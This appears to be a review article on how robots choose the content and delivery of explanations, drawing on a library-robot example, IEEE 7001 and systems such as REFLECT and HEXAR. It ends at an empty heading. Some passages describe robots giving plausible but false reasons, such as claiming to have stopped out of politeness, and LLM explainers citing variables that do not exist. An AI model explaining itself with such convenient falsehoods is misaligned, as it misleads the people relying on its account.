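# Adaptive explanations from robots: deciding what to explain and how to explain it

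## What it means for a robot to explain itself

Explainable robotics studies robots that can tell people what they are doing and why. It overlaps with explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make the decisions of software understandable, and with human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots deal with each other. A robot can explain itself through speech, text, pictures or gestures. Its explanation is adaptive if the reasons it gives, or the way it gives them, depend on the situation or on the listener, meaning the person who receives the explanation, whether or not it is spoken.

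### A robot in a library

A library robot is fetching a book for a visitor when a chair blocks the aisle and it has to stop near a reader. Halilovic, Hasic and Krivic (2026) used almost the same scene in their experiments for *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation*, and they note that a robot should do more than report a blocked path. The people nearby could help, but only if they know which object is in the way and what moving it would achieve.

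The robot could truthfully say any of these things:

- A chair is standing in the aisle.
- The gap beside the chair is 50 centimetres wide, and I need 70.
- My route planner has found no way through this aisle.
- I am fetching a book for a visitor at the desk.
- I may not push furniture.
- I could go round by the back aisle, which takes two minutes longer.
- If somebody moved the chair, I could go on.

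A robot's explanation has content, which is the facts and reasons the robot chooses to give, and delivery, which is the words, medium, order and timing it uses to give them. Suppose a robot stops and chooses to explain that a chair is blocking it. It can say "There is a chair in my way" aloud, show the same words on a screen, point at the chair with its arm or project a ring of light around it. It can ask for help before or after giving the reason, and it can speak as soon as it stops or wait until someone asks.

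Roboticists use everyday words to describe what goes on inside a robot. The robot's goal is the state it has to bring about, such as the book being in the visitor's hands. Its plan is a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. *Towards Probabilistic Planning of Explanations for Robot Navigation* (Halilovic, Krivic and Canal, 2024) gives such a plan for a robot librarian: it drives to the book, picks it up, drives to the visitor and, because it is late, explains itself. The explanation is one of the actions in the plan. A belief is anything the robot's software currently represents as true, such as the presence of a chair in the aisle, and it can be false if the robot has mistaken a shadow for a chair. An intention is a commitment to a particular action or plan. The robot intends to drive down the aisle only because doing so serves the goal, and it can drop the intention and keep the goal.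 Programmers can build a robot around these concepts, and in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), the robot explains a surprising action by drawing on the beliefs and intentions behind it.

A log is the robot's running record of what it sensed, decided and did. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to write text from huge amounts of existing text, and it can turn log entries into a readable answer. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* that without the log, the model may produce a plausible answer that has nothing to do with the robot's actual behaviour.

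### Product and process

The word "explanation" has two senses, and researchers switch between them. In one sense, an explanation is a product, an answer to a why-question. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a long survey of findings from philosophy and psychology, defines it this way. For example, a robot asked "Why did you stop?" might answer "Because a chair blocks the aisle." Anyone can write that answer down and check it against the robot's log.

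As a process, an explanation takes place between two parties. One works out the causes of an event, selects some of them, and conveys them to the other until he or she understands the event well enough. Miller quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton, who treats "explain" as a verb with three places to fill: "Someone explains something to someone." On this view, the sentence about the chair may be only the start of the explanation. The reader may object that the robot could have gone another way, and the robot then has to respond. Papagni and Koeszegi (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, describe a negotiation, possibly over several turns, that succeeds when both parties find the account plausible. The process can also begin before anyone asks a question. Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures*, gives the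 example of a person who silently smiles and looks at a robot that has just failed, and argues that the robot should treat such signs as a need for explanation.

The process of explaining can go well even when the explanation is wrong. Papagni and Koeszegi put plausibility before accuracy because, they argue, people look for plausible stories more than true ones. Miller allows that an explanation that is less likely to be true may even work better if the aim is to win someone's trust. A library robot that falsely claimed to have stopped out of politeness, to let the reader finish browsing, would satisfy most readers. Asking listeners only whether they are satisfied will not reveal that such an explanation is false.

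Defining explanations as answers to why-questions also leaves out much of what people want to know. Wachowiak and colleagues showed 100 people films and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. Only 9.8 per cent were why-questions, and participants ranked these second from last in importance. The largest group, 21.4 per cent, asked for details of what the robot had done. Surprise is a main reason for asking why, and the films came from public demonstrations, in which presumably little goes wrong. People may well ask why more often when a robot has just stopped in an aisle. Miller himself accepts that explanations can also answer what- and how-questions.

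### Three findings about how people explain

Miller drew four findings from more than 250 publications. Three have become standard reference points for explainable robots: explanations are contrastive, selected and social.

People who ask why an event happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, so the explanation they want is contrastive. The literature calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil. When the reader in the aisle asks "Why did you stop?", the foil may be that the robot pushes the chair aside, and the answer is that it is not allowed to push furniture. The visitor at the desk, using the same words, may mean "instead of taking the back aisle", and the answer is that the detour takes longer than waiting a moment for help. "There is a chair" answers neither of them, because the chair would be there whether or not the robot stopped. In the collection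 by Wachowiak and colleagues, only 28 per cent of why-questions named a foil, so the robot will often have to guess it. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber do not think a foil always exists, because some people ask out of curiosity and want the whole chain of causes.

People select which causes to include in an explanation because the full list is useless. The robot stopped because of the chair, but also because of whoever left it there, the robot's width, the safety margin in its software and the visitor's request for a book. People name one or two causes and tend to choose abnormal ones. In Miller's example, a faulty seal explains the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger better than oxygen in the atmosphere does, even though the oxygen is the more certain cause. In the library, the chair is abnormal because it is out of place, unlike the robot's width, which has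 not changed.

Explanations are social in that the explainer fits them to what the listener already seems to believe. The reader, who can see the chair, needs to hear only that moving it would help, while the visitor at the desk cannot see the aisle and has to hear about the chair first. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning, connects all three properties to model reconciliation, a method for correcting the listener's mistaken beliefs about the robot.

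Miller's fourth finding is that statistics make poor explanations unless they come with a cause. A robot that says "Nine times out of ten I stop for furniture" has not explained why it stopped this time.

All this evidence comes from people explaining things to people, and it applies to robots only if people expect similar reasons from a machine. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, tested this with 180 British residents. Each saw a picture of one of three household robots and wrote down how it would explain ten of its actions, giving 1,800 explanations in total. Most explanations referred to something the robot perceived, wanted or knew. These were more common the more human the robot looked, but they were the majority even for a Toyota robot that scores under 10 out of 100 for human likeness. However, the coding was generous,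 counting "The fridge was empty" as a perception and "To keep the plant healthy" as a desire. The study is therefore good evidence that people expect a robot to say what it detected and what its action was for, but weaker evidence that they think the robot has a mind.

### How robots differ from software that classifies

Much research on explainable AI concerns classifiers, such as a system that diagnoses influenza and gives joint pain as the reason. The user set the task and knows what the program is doing. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) contrasts this with a household robot that is asked for a cold fizzy drink and heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The person who asked may wonder what it is doing (getting a drink from the pantry), how the drink will be cold (it will add ice) and why it is going there (a younger brother drank the cold one this morning).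 These questions come up while the robot is moving, and its next action may change them. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) adds that physical action widens the range of behaviour that needs explaining.

Robots also act in front of people who have not asked them for anything. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) staged a difficulty on their university campus by steering a remote-controlled machine that resembled a delivery robot into a puddle full of leaves. The explanation was on a screen behind two lenses, which flipped open so that passers-by could look in. Over 15.5 hours, some 13,000 people walked past, as the team's traffic counts imply, and on 29 occasions an individual or a group stopped to help. Of 21 people who noticed the robot, walked on and gave an interview, nine had not realised that it needed help. Two took its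 waving flag for a greeting, and three thought its beep was only meant to get their attention so that they would not bump into it. Because the researchers hid the explanation on purpose, the low rate of help is weak evidence about robots that explain themselves openly. The misreadings are more informative, because the flag and the beep were meant to attract help.

People see intentions in very simple movements. In a 1944 experiment recounted by Miller, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a film of two triangles and a circle moving, and the viewers described the shapes as having motives, emotions and characters. Participants in *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024) called a stuck robot "frustrated" and "helpless" after watching how it moved. *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* says that people may treat robots as if they had mental states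 because this is a convenient way to predict them, so such descriptions need not mean that people believe the robot has feelings. But *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* cautions that skill at reading human behaviour may fail with robots.

*Playing the robot's advocate* (2025) describes an exchange in which a bystander credited a robot with a reason it didn't have. A humanoid robot had just explained the origin of its name, Pepper, to a small group. One of them laughed, and the robot said "pardon", as it is programmed to do whenever it picks up sound without recognisable words. The bystander thought the robot was being polite, and that the woman who laughed should now introduce herself because the robot had done so. *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that people make up explanations when a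 robot leaves its behaviour unexplained, and that some of these explanations are dangerous. For example, a library visitor who thinks the library robot has stopped to let people pass may squeeze in front of it just as it sets off again.

### Readable motion and technical documents

A robot can also make itself understood without explaining anything. If it swings out early towards the free side of the aisle, the reader sees where it is heading. Miller treats this as a separate approach, in which the machine considers people's understanding when choosing what to do. Sakai and Nagai describe a trade-off between the two approaches. A predictable plan removes the need for an explanation, which suits a rescue team with no time to talk. A robot at home has time to explain, and it more often does things its owner would not expect.

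Anjomshoae and colleagues count only explicit communicative acts that aim to increase somebody else's knowledge as explanations. A robot that merely chooses the plans people expect is therefore not explaining itself, but a movement can be an explanation. Kontogiorgos describes a robot with two arms, no head and no voice, which makes a sudden arm movement to indicate that it cannot grasp an object. The movement does nothing for the task and serves only to inform. It is less clear whether a movement counts when it both informs and serves the task, as when a robot backs away from the chair and shows that it has given up on the aisle.

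Another difference is that technical documentation describes how robots of a given type work in general, while the everyday explanations that Miller studies concern a particular event, such as a robot's stop beside a particular chair. Giving someone the robot's log would not explain that event either. Miller calls displaying a chain of causes "causal attribution" and says it is not an explanation, because most lay people cannot be expected to interpret the chain. A person or program still has to select causes from it with a listener in mind.

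### The field in 2019

Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed research on robots and software agents that explain their own goal-directed behaviour. Their review was systematic, meaning that they searched the literature by fixed rules so that others could repeat the search. They began with 303 papers and kept 62, of which two dated from 2009 and 18 from 2018. In 39 of the 62, the method of explanation was not based on any theory from psychology or the social sciences, and 32 per cent contained no evaluation.

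The review also recorded what each system took into account. In 43 per cent of the papers, the explanation depended on the context, such as the robot's surroundings. In 10 per cent it depended on the user, such as their age or preferences, and in 6 per cent on both, so only about ten papers in a decade considered the user. The remaining 41 per cent considered neither. Text accounted for 47 per cent of the forms of presentation and speech for 3 per cent, partly because more than half of the papers dealt with software agents rather than robots. Of the future challenges named in the papers, 29 per cent concerned how to communicate explanations and 8 per cent concerned fitting them to the person.

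## What to explain and how to explain it: the two decisions defined

### Programs that write and people who speak

The distinction between content and delivery is older than explainable robotics. It comes from computational linguistics, where researchers wanted programs to write English from stored data. In *Strategy and tactics*, Thompson (1977) sketched an early model of language production with a strategic half that decides what to say and a tactical half that decides how to say it.

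McKeown's *The TEXT System for Natural Language Generation* (1982) describes the two problems that any program that generates language has to solve. The first is "determining the content and textual shape of what is to be said", and the second is turning the resulting message into English. Earlier researchers had concentrated on grammar and word choice and taken the message as given. McKeown's program, TEXT, also determined the message. It answered questions about a database of vehicles and weapons at the US Office of Naval Research.

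When somebody asks what a ship is, TEXT first selects the part of the database that might be relevant. It then picks a schema, a pattern that McKeown had found in the way people write such answers. The schema for definitions starts by assigning the thing to a class, can go on to its properties, and includes at least one example. TEXT fills the schema with facts, and where several would fit, it chooses the one most closely connected to what came before. The result is a message in a formal notation. The tactical component then applies a grammar to turn the message into English, producing "A ship is a water-going vehicle that travels on the surface", followed by details and an example.

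In *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*, Ehud Reiter later found that almost all applied systems take the same first step. They decide what information to communicate, which is usually called content determination. Maybury (1991) applied the sequence to programs that explain, which were meant to define terms, narrate events, clarify plans and argue for a course of action. For each task, they would select, structure and order the content before putting it into English.

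People seem to go through similar stages. *Speaking* (Levelt, 1989), a book on the psychology of language production, analyzes one sentence from a recorded college interview. An academic asks an applicant of about 18 whether Othello is a tragedy of circumstance or of character. After a long silence, the applicant replies that he doesn't know the play well enough. On Levelt's account, he first forms the intention to admit his ignorance politely. He then selects information to convey it, choosing the state of his knowledge over a blunt statement that he cannot answer. Levelt calls these two steps macroplanning. During microplanning, the applicant decides what to treat as familiar (the play, which the academic has just mentioned) and what to stress as new (how well he knows it). He then finds the words and arranges them, a stage called grammatical encoding.

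Macroplanning corresponds to deciding what to explain, and grammatical encoding is part of how to explain it. Microplanning is harder to classify because it adds no facts but affects what the listener takes to be the main point.

The order of the facts is also hard to assign to either decision. McKeown, Reiter and Maybury all settle it along with the choice of facts, before the wording. *Development of interactive empowerment services in support of personalised medicine* similarly treats choosing and organising relevant information for patients as one process and presenting it as another. Yet the paper also discusses, as a matter of presentation, the suggestion that doctors give the most important information at the start of a consultation and again at the end. A designer who wants to keep the two decisions separate needs a rule for such cases.

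### A working definition

The rule used from here on is this reference's own working definition:

Two explanations have the same content if a listener who fully understands either one ends up with the same beliefs about why the robot acted. Any other difference between them is a difference in delivery.

Five pairs of sentences from the library, where a chair has stopped the robot in an aisle, show how it works:

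- "I stopped because a chair blocks the aisle" and "A chair blocks the aisle, so I stopped" have the same content. Only the order differs.
- "My route planner has found no way through this aisle" and "I can't find a way through this aisle" have the same content too. The first may puzzle a reader who has never heard of a route planner, but the definition assumes full understanding, so the puzzlement is a fault of delivery.
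- "A chair blocks the aisle" and "I may not push furniture" differ in content, although both are true of the same stop. One tells the listener about an obstacle and the other about a rule.
- "The gap is too narrow for me" and "The gap is 50 centimetres wide, and I need 70" differ in content, because only the second lets the listener work out that the robot is short of 20 centimetres. A designer could easily regard this choice as one of style, and level of detail is among the disputed cases.
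- "A chair is in my way" and "Somebody has left a chair in my way" sound like the same remark in two tones of voice. They differ in content, because the second traces the stop back to a person.

The definition treats order as part of delivery, unlike McKeown's practice, because a listener who fully understands the same reasons in a different order still believes the same things about the stop. It treats comparisons with other options as content. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) also separates content from presentation, but it puts these comparisons under presentation. They are content here because they change what the listener believes. If the library robot adds that the back aisle would take two minutes longer, the listener learns why the robot rejected that route.

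The definition relies on an ideal listener, whom no robot will ever meet. It also covers only beliefs about why the robot acted. An apology before the reason doesn't change those beliefs, so it counts as delivery, even if the listener comes away thinking better of the robot.

### Where roboticists draw the line

Sakai and Nagai set out four requirements for a robot that can explain itself:

1. It has a representation of its own decisions, made up of states and actions that people can interpret.
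2. It estimates how the listener sees the situation and how the listener would plan in it.
3. It works out what information the listener needs in order to make sense of the robot's plan.
4. It converts that information into language or images.

The first three requirements concern content, and delivery begins with the fourth. The first two give the robot what it needs to choose content well. Sakai and Nagai show why the robot needs to estimate the listener's knowledge, using the example of a toddler whose parents have always opened the front door. An adult who has to open the door will think of the key, but the toddler needs to be told about the key, the keyhole and which way to turn the key.

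They also write the requirements as a formula. Let Π be the listener's picture of the situation, as the robot estimates it, π the robot's actual plan, and ε the explanation. In simplified notation, the robot looks for an ε such that

Π + ε → Π′, and planning from Π′ leads to π.

The visitor at the library desk thinks the aisle is empty, so they think the robot should drive down it. Suppose ε consists of two facts: a chair blocks the aisle, and going around would take longer than waiting for help. Once the visitor knows both facts, waiting in the aisle also makes sense to them.

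So far ε is only information inside the robot. Sakai and Nagai therefore refine the formula:

Π + dec(enc(ε)) → Π′.

Here enc is the robot's encoding of the information into words or pictures, and dec is the listener's recovery of the information from them. The robot decides on content by choosing ε and on delivery by choosing enc. The working definition assumes full understanding, or dec(enc(ε)) = ε, which means the listener recovers exactly the information the robot put in. When delivery fails, the listener recovers something else or nothing.

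Sakai and Nagai found that many researchers had studied what a robot should answer, but almost none had studied tone, approach and style of interaction. Their own survey also concentrates on the meaning of the answers.

Both decisions also appear in a technical standard. In March 2022 IEEE, an international organisation of engineers, published IEEE 7001, which sets testable levels of transparency for robots and other autonomous systems but does not tell designers how to reach them. The draft, which Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain in *IEEE P7001*, defines transparency as the transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and presented at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the recipient. Honesty and relevance concern what to explain, form concerns how to explain it, and the level of abstraction could fall under either.

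The standard has separate scales for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers, each running from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Winfield and colleagues give a shortened version of the users' scale for robots. At level 1, a manual describes how the robot will behave in different circumstances, and at level 2 the manual is an interactive visualisation or simulation. Level 3 requires a function that answers "Why did you just do that?", and level 4 one that answers "What would you do if ...?" Levels 3 and 4 specify the kind of question but leave delivery largely open, so the level 3 answer may be displayed or spoken text.

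Level 5 has no definition in that shortened version. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) quotes the August 2021 draft, which defines it as a "continuous explanation of the behaviour, which adapts to the user's needs and context", and reports that the published standard contains no significant changes relevant to the study. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) quotes a fuller phrase, "information needs". Level 5 therefore requires a robot that can vary both the content of its explanations and their delivery. It has to change the content to suit what its user needs to know, and it may have to change the delivery to suit the context, for example by putting its reasons on a screen because the reading room is silent.

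Few systems are likely to come close to level 5 of the IEEE standard. In 2021 Winfield and colleagues judged even levels 3 and 4 to be beyond the state of the art in robotics, though methods were emerging. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) grades systems on a different scale, also from 0 to 5, and finds none above level 2. A system at that level recognises when its behaviour needs explaining and provides an explanation unprompted. The two scales measure different things, so this result does not show how many robots would reach IEEE level 5.

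Not every robot needs to reach it. For an imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner, Winfield and colleagues ask only for levels 1 and 2, because it has few behaviours and lights and sounds can indicate them. Schor and colleagues asked people who design such systems about the standard's recommendations, and many did not find them particularly appropriate.

### Two confusions about "what" and "how"

"How to explain" can be confused with explaining how a robot does something. If a visitor asks how the library robot will get a book down from the top shelf, the robot may answer that it will raise its platform and then extend its arm. That answer is content, so it belongs to the decision about what to explain. The robot still has to decide how to explain it, whether aloud, in a diagram or by demonstration.

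A second confusion comes from the question words that many papers list. Sakai and Nagai sort the questions people ask a robot into "what", "how" and "why". These categories describe the content people request, and the robot must still deliver each answer in some way. In the same survey, they also write that a robot must consider what answer to give and how to answer, and there "what" and "how" do refer to the two design decisions.

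*Robot Explanation Identity* (Halilovic and Krivic, 2024) uses "what" in another sense. It treats what, when, how and how long to explain as separate design decisions, and "what" means the thing that calls for an explanation, usually the robot's last mistake. A robot that has decided to explain its stop in the aisle has settled "what" in this sense, but still has to choose between citing the chair, the rule against pushing furniture and the length of the detour. The paper's "how" is narrower than delivery. It covers only the medium, such as speech, text or lights, while timing and length are separate decisions.

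In *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* (2025), "what" means verbosity and "why" means justification. At low verbosity the robot gives short and possibly ambiguous explanations, and at high verbosity it gives precise and detailed ones. It also either justifies its decision or does not, which makes four levels of explanation. By the working definition, adding a justification changes the content. Verbosity mixes the two decisions, because a short explanation may leave out facts, which changes the content, or may convey the right content in ambiguous words. If listeners did better with the precise and detailed version, either the extra facts or the clearer wording could be the reason.

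### Telling the failures apart

An explanation can fail in its content, in its delivery or in both, and each failure needs a different repair. In the library, where the robot wants the reader's help with the chair, the possibilities look like this:

| | Good delivery | Bad delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Right content | The robot turns to the reader and says, "I can't get past this chair, but I could if you moved it." It needs no repair. | The same sentence appears on a screen that faces the wall. Keep the reasons, and change the words, medium, order or moment. |
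| Wrong content | The robot says clearly, "I've stopped so that you can browse in peace", which is false. Go back to the log and choose other reasons. The voice and the moment can stay. | The screen facing the wall shows "Battery low", which is false. Correct the reasons first and the delivery afterwards. |

Content can be wrong because it is false or because it tells readers something they already know, such as that the chair is there. Readers who are told what they already know will probably ask another question, which tends to reveal the problem, but a plausible falsehood may go unnoticed. So when both content and delivery are bad, it matters which is fixed first. If a technician turns the screen round before correcting the message, more people will wrongly believe that the battery is low.

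To look for the fault in an explanation, a designer can first compare the robot's log with the message the robot meant to convey. If they don't match, the content is false. The designer can then compare that message with the listener's account of why the robot stopped. If the message was "a chair blocks my way" and the listener reports that the robot wanted to let people pass, the delivery has failed. If everything matches and the listener still asks why the robot did not go round, the content was true but did not address what the listener wanted to know.

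Such a diagnosis requires a record of the intended message. Without one, the designer can see that a sentence departs from the log but cannot tell whether the reason was badly chosen or the wording distorted a good one.

### The argument for deciding separately

The case for building a robot that settles its content first and its delivery second rests on several premises, which are not equally secure.

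First, the robot must be able to store its reasons separately from the words that express them. The program TEXT does this by completing its message before it applies the grammar. A robot that plans with explicit goals and rules can do the same by listing the facts that made it reject a route. A large language model that goes straight from log entries to finished sentences produces no such list unless the designer asks for one. Designers can therefore build robots that meet this requirement.

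If the reasons exist separately, the designer can check whether they are true before anyone puts them into words. Winikoff and colleagues treat it as a basic requirement that explanations match the system's actual reasoning, and warn that an invented explanation may be worse than none. They describe two ways to meet this requirement. The more direct one is to take the explanation from the part of the program that made the decision, or from a log of what the system did and which factors it considered. The other is to build a second, simpler model of the system and take the explanation from that. Because this model can give reasons that the real system never had, its designers have to test it, for example by changing a supposed reason and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In the library example, they could run the robot in a simulated aisle without the chair. If the robot still stops, the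 chair was not the reason, or at least not the whole reason.

This kind of test applies to a claim rather than its wording, so one test could cover a spoken sentence, a line on a screen and a French translation, as long as the wording doesn't change the claim. Suppose the tested claim is that a chair blocks the aisle, and a language model rewrites it as "Somebody has left a chair in my way". The rewrite adds an untested cause, that somebody left the chair there. The value of checking the claim early depends on how often rewriting adds or loses reasons, which is an empirical question.

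Separating the two decisions should also let designers reuse parts of a system. McKeown expected that the rules TEXT uses to match facts to its schemas could move to another database unchanged. A different type of system, such as a tutor, would need new rules, because which facts are relevant depends on what the explanation is for. Halilovic and Krivic want a robot to reuse its work within a single conversation by redoing only the steps that need changing. If a person did not hear the robot, for example, it could show the same reasons on its screen without choosing them again.

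Tracing a fault in an explanation to its content or its delivery assumes that the two affect listeners separately, which may not be true. A change of medium may affect how much of the content people take in, or which of two reasons they regard as the main one. The effect of a delivery may then depend on the content, so a designer who has found the best voice for one explanation cannot assume that it is best for another. To settle this, experiments must vary content and delivery independently and measure what listeners believe afterwards, as well as how much they liked the explanation.

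The argument also assumes that a robot can choose its content well without knowing how it will deliver it. Levelt's example of the applicant casts doubt on this. The applicant's wish to be polite concerned manner, but Levelt thinks it affected which information he chose to express. He may also have begun with "I" before he had finally decided what to say, because the silence had become awkward. Levelt regards the components of speech as specialised and largely autonomous, but he also thinks they work in parallel, so a later stage can start before an earlier one has finished.

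A robot can face the same pressures. If its display holds only six words, it cannot mention both the chair and the detour, and if it can point at the chair, it does not need to describe it. A robot that chooses its content before its delivery may pick reasons that do not fit the medium and have to start again. If this happens often, a designer can let the robot choose both together and still have it record the chosen reasons separately, so that somebody can check them against the log.

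## Where the content of an explanation comes from

A robot needs access to true reasons before it can choose which to give, and its design determines where it gets them. A robot that plans with explicit beliefs and intentions can cite those, and one with an ontology, a formal description of kinds of things and how they relate, can draw on that. Other robots have a decision structure that a program can search, a record of sensor data, or data kept by separate components. Some newer robots run on a single neural network, and the only reasons they can offer are sentences the network itself has written.

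### Searching a behaviour tree

Many robots use a behaviour tree, a branching structure of checks and actions, to decide what to do. At regular intervals the program sends a signal from the top of the tree down its branches, from left to right. A check reports success or failure, and an action can also report that it is still running. Two kinds of branching point control the order. A sequence works through its branches until one fails, and a fallback until one succeeds. Both also stop at a branch that is still running.

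The library robot could run on this small tree:

- Fallback
  - Sequence
    - Check: is the aisle free?
    - Action: drive down the aisle
  - Action: wait and ask for help

When a chair is in the aisle, the check fails. The sequence stops there, so the robot never starts driving. The sequence also reports failure, so the fallback moves on to waiting.

An engineer can read this off the tree, but a library visitor cannot. Earlier methods could answer "Why are you doing this?" by naming a branch higher up, according to Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, but not "Why didn't you do that?" Their own method answers such contrastive questions by building and searching a causal model, a network of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the library it would work like this:

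1. As the tree runs, the robot records the result of each check and action, and every change in the variables that describe its surroundings.
2. A program turns the tree into a causal model. The shape of the tree supplies some of the arrows. For example, the robot drives only if the check succeeds.
3. The designer supplies the rest: which variables each check or action reads or changes, and how these variables affect each other. Here, a chair in the aisle means that the aisle is not free.
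4. A visitor asks why the robot did not drive down the aisle. A person or another program has to translate the question into a formal query.
5. The search program goes back to the recorded moment and changes one variable at a time, recalculating everything that follows from it. If a change makes the robot drive, the variable's actual value is a reason. If no single change is enough, the program tries two at once, and so on up to a limit.

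Six variables can affect whether this robot drives. Three record whether the top of the tree, the sequence and the check ran, and switching any of these off does not make the robot drive. Changing any of the other three makes it drive: the result of the check, the state of the aisle or the presence of the chair. The method therefore returns three explanations, each of which gives a reason and what would have happened otherwise. One of them, in plain English, is "I didn't drive down the aisle because there was a chair in it. Without the chair, I would have."

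The search finds only causes that are in the model. If the designer forgets to link the chair to the state of the aisle, the robot can report that the aisle was not free but will never mention the chair. It also cannot cite the rule against pushing furniture, because this tree has no pushing action and no variable for permission. The designer may have left the action out because of that rule, but the rule was not part of the robot's computation.

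Love and colleagues tested their method by running the same tree twice, changing one starting condition the second time. They then asked about the first difference in behaviour and checked whether the explanations included the changed condition. The change affected behaviour in 687 of 1,800 comparisons with randomly generated trees, and in 196 of 200 in a larger simulation where a robot led a memory exercise for simulated users. The method found the cause in all of these cases. Two LLMs with the same information about the memory exercise found it in 6 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, and sometimes cited variables that did not exist.

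The perfect score is due in large part to the set-up. The researchers gave the method a causal model that matched the rules of the simulation, and they assumed that the same conditions always lead to the same behaviour. A real robot has noisy sensors, and its designers know its surroundings less well. The two LLMs are also small by the standards of 2026, so their results are weak evidence about the best current models. Love and colleagues did not test the explanations on users. A single question could also produce as many as 37 explanations, so the robot would still need a way to choose among them.

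### Summarising what the sensors recorded

A robot without a causal model may still have recordings. In 2023, Liu, Bahety and Song, in *REFLECT*, used an LLM to explain a robot's failures from its camera images, sound and movements. Raw recordings contain far too much for an LLM to work through, so REFLECT condenses them into a summary with three levels:

- The sensory level lists the objects in each image, their states and their positions relative to each other, and labels the sounds.
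- The event level keeps only the moments when that list changes, a sound starts or stops, or a step of the plan ends. It describes these moments in text.
- The subgoal level keeps only the situation at the end of each step of the plan.

REFLECT then questions the LLM in stages, first asking whether the robot achieved each subgoal. If the robot missed one, the LLM receives the events up to that point and explains what went wrong. In one example, a robot reached the stove without the pot it was supposed to be carrying, and the events showed that it had dropped the pot eight seconds earlier. If the robot achieved every subgoal but the task still failed, the LLM compares the plan with the final situation. In one such case, it found that the robot had put a pot on one burner and turned on another.

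In the library, the subgoal "reach the shelf" would fail. The LLM would then read that the robot had been driving down the aisle, that it had stopped and that a chair was in front of it, and would probably infer that the chair was in the way.

In simulation, human judges found 88.4 per cent of the explanations correct and informative when the robot had carried out its plan badly, and 84.2 per cent when the plan itself was wrong. When the researchers dropped the staged questions and asked the LLM directly for an explanation, the figures fell to 46.5 and 61.4 per cent. The simulation gave REFLECT exact information about which objects were present and what state they were in. With real recordings, errors in recognising objects lowered performance somewhat.

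REFLECT can explain what happened to a robot and where its plan went wrong. It cannot show why the robot made a particular decision unless the reason appears in the recordings or the plan. In the real-world tests, a person steered the robot arm by remote control, so the robot made no decisions to explain. If the library robot stopped because of a software fault just as it reached the chair, the same summary could lead the LLM to name the chair as the cause.

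Later systems have mostly used failure explanations to help robots recover or improve. *FailSafe* (2025) pairs them with corrective movements, because current robot models often cannot act on corrections given in words. *Guardian* (2025) trains a model to reason step by step about whether a robot has failed, using examples written by another model that was given the correct cause. ARMOR, the system in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026), repeatedly revises its decision about whether the robot failed and its explanation.

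The newest systems put more weight on evidence. *Embodied-Harness* (2026) warns that an LLM reflecting freely may produce explanations that the observations do not support, and bases each diagnosis on the record of the attempt. *F4R* (2026) replaces free text with a form in which the system enters the first moment at which the failure is visible, the object involved, the operation that failed, the type of failure, the evidence in the images and its own confidence. A designer can check each entry separately. However, the form describes the failure as it appears on camera and has no entry for the robot's reasons.

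### Sending each question to the right explainer

Most robots consist of several components that work in different ways, so a method that suits one may not suit another. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, gave each of five components of a home-assistance robot its own explainer:

| Component | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | An LLM reads the user's request, the plan and the status of each step. |
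| Navigation | An LLM reads the navigation logs, without repetitive and irrelevant entries. |
| Asking a person for help | A causal model, adapted from the behaviour-tree method, finds the reason for a failure, and an LLM words it. |
| Speech | A fixed sentence covers one failure, running out of time. |
| Pizza recommendations | A standard technique called LIME ranks the ingredients by their influence on the choice. |

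A selector sends each question to one explainer. It first checks whether the latest plan was invalid or one of its steps failed. If so, it chooses the explainer for the component where the problem occurred. Otherwise, an LLM picks the explainer that best fits the question. For example, "Why did you stop?" would go to the library robot's navigation explainer if the chair had caused the driving step to fail.

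The researchers compared HEXAR with a single LLM that read all the logs, and with a version that ran all five explainers and had an LLM merge their answers. They staged 20 situations with a real robot in a studio apartment, such as a person refusing to help or an obstacle blocking the way. They recorded each with three versions of the instruction and asked three questions about every recording, which gave 180 explanations per method.

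| | HEXAR | All five explainers, merged | One LLM with all the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation contained the root cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| Explanation contained false information | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Root cause and nothing false | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| Average time | 1.73 s | 10.05 s | 7.86 s |

The merged version usually included the right answer but spoiled it with errors, mostly because the planning explainer reported faults in sound plans. Consulting fewer sources made the explanations more accurate. The single LLM did worst on the skill of asking for help, and the causal model was much better at finding the reason in those cases.

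Three of the researchers judged the explanations themselves, though without knowing which method had produced each one, and they rarely disagreed. The results come from one robot and one home. This version of HEXAR uses only one explainer for each question, so it can miss a cause that involves two components. After a failure, it sends every question about the task to the component that failed, even if the person wants to know something else. Because several of its explainers use an LLM, its explanations can still be wrong.

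The selector chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. In the remaining case, someone asked why the robot had not gone to the living room, and the plan had no step for going there. The selector sent the question to the navigation explainer, which gave the true but unhelpful answer that it did not have enough information.

### True reasons and convincing ones

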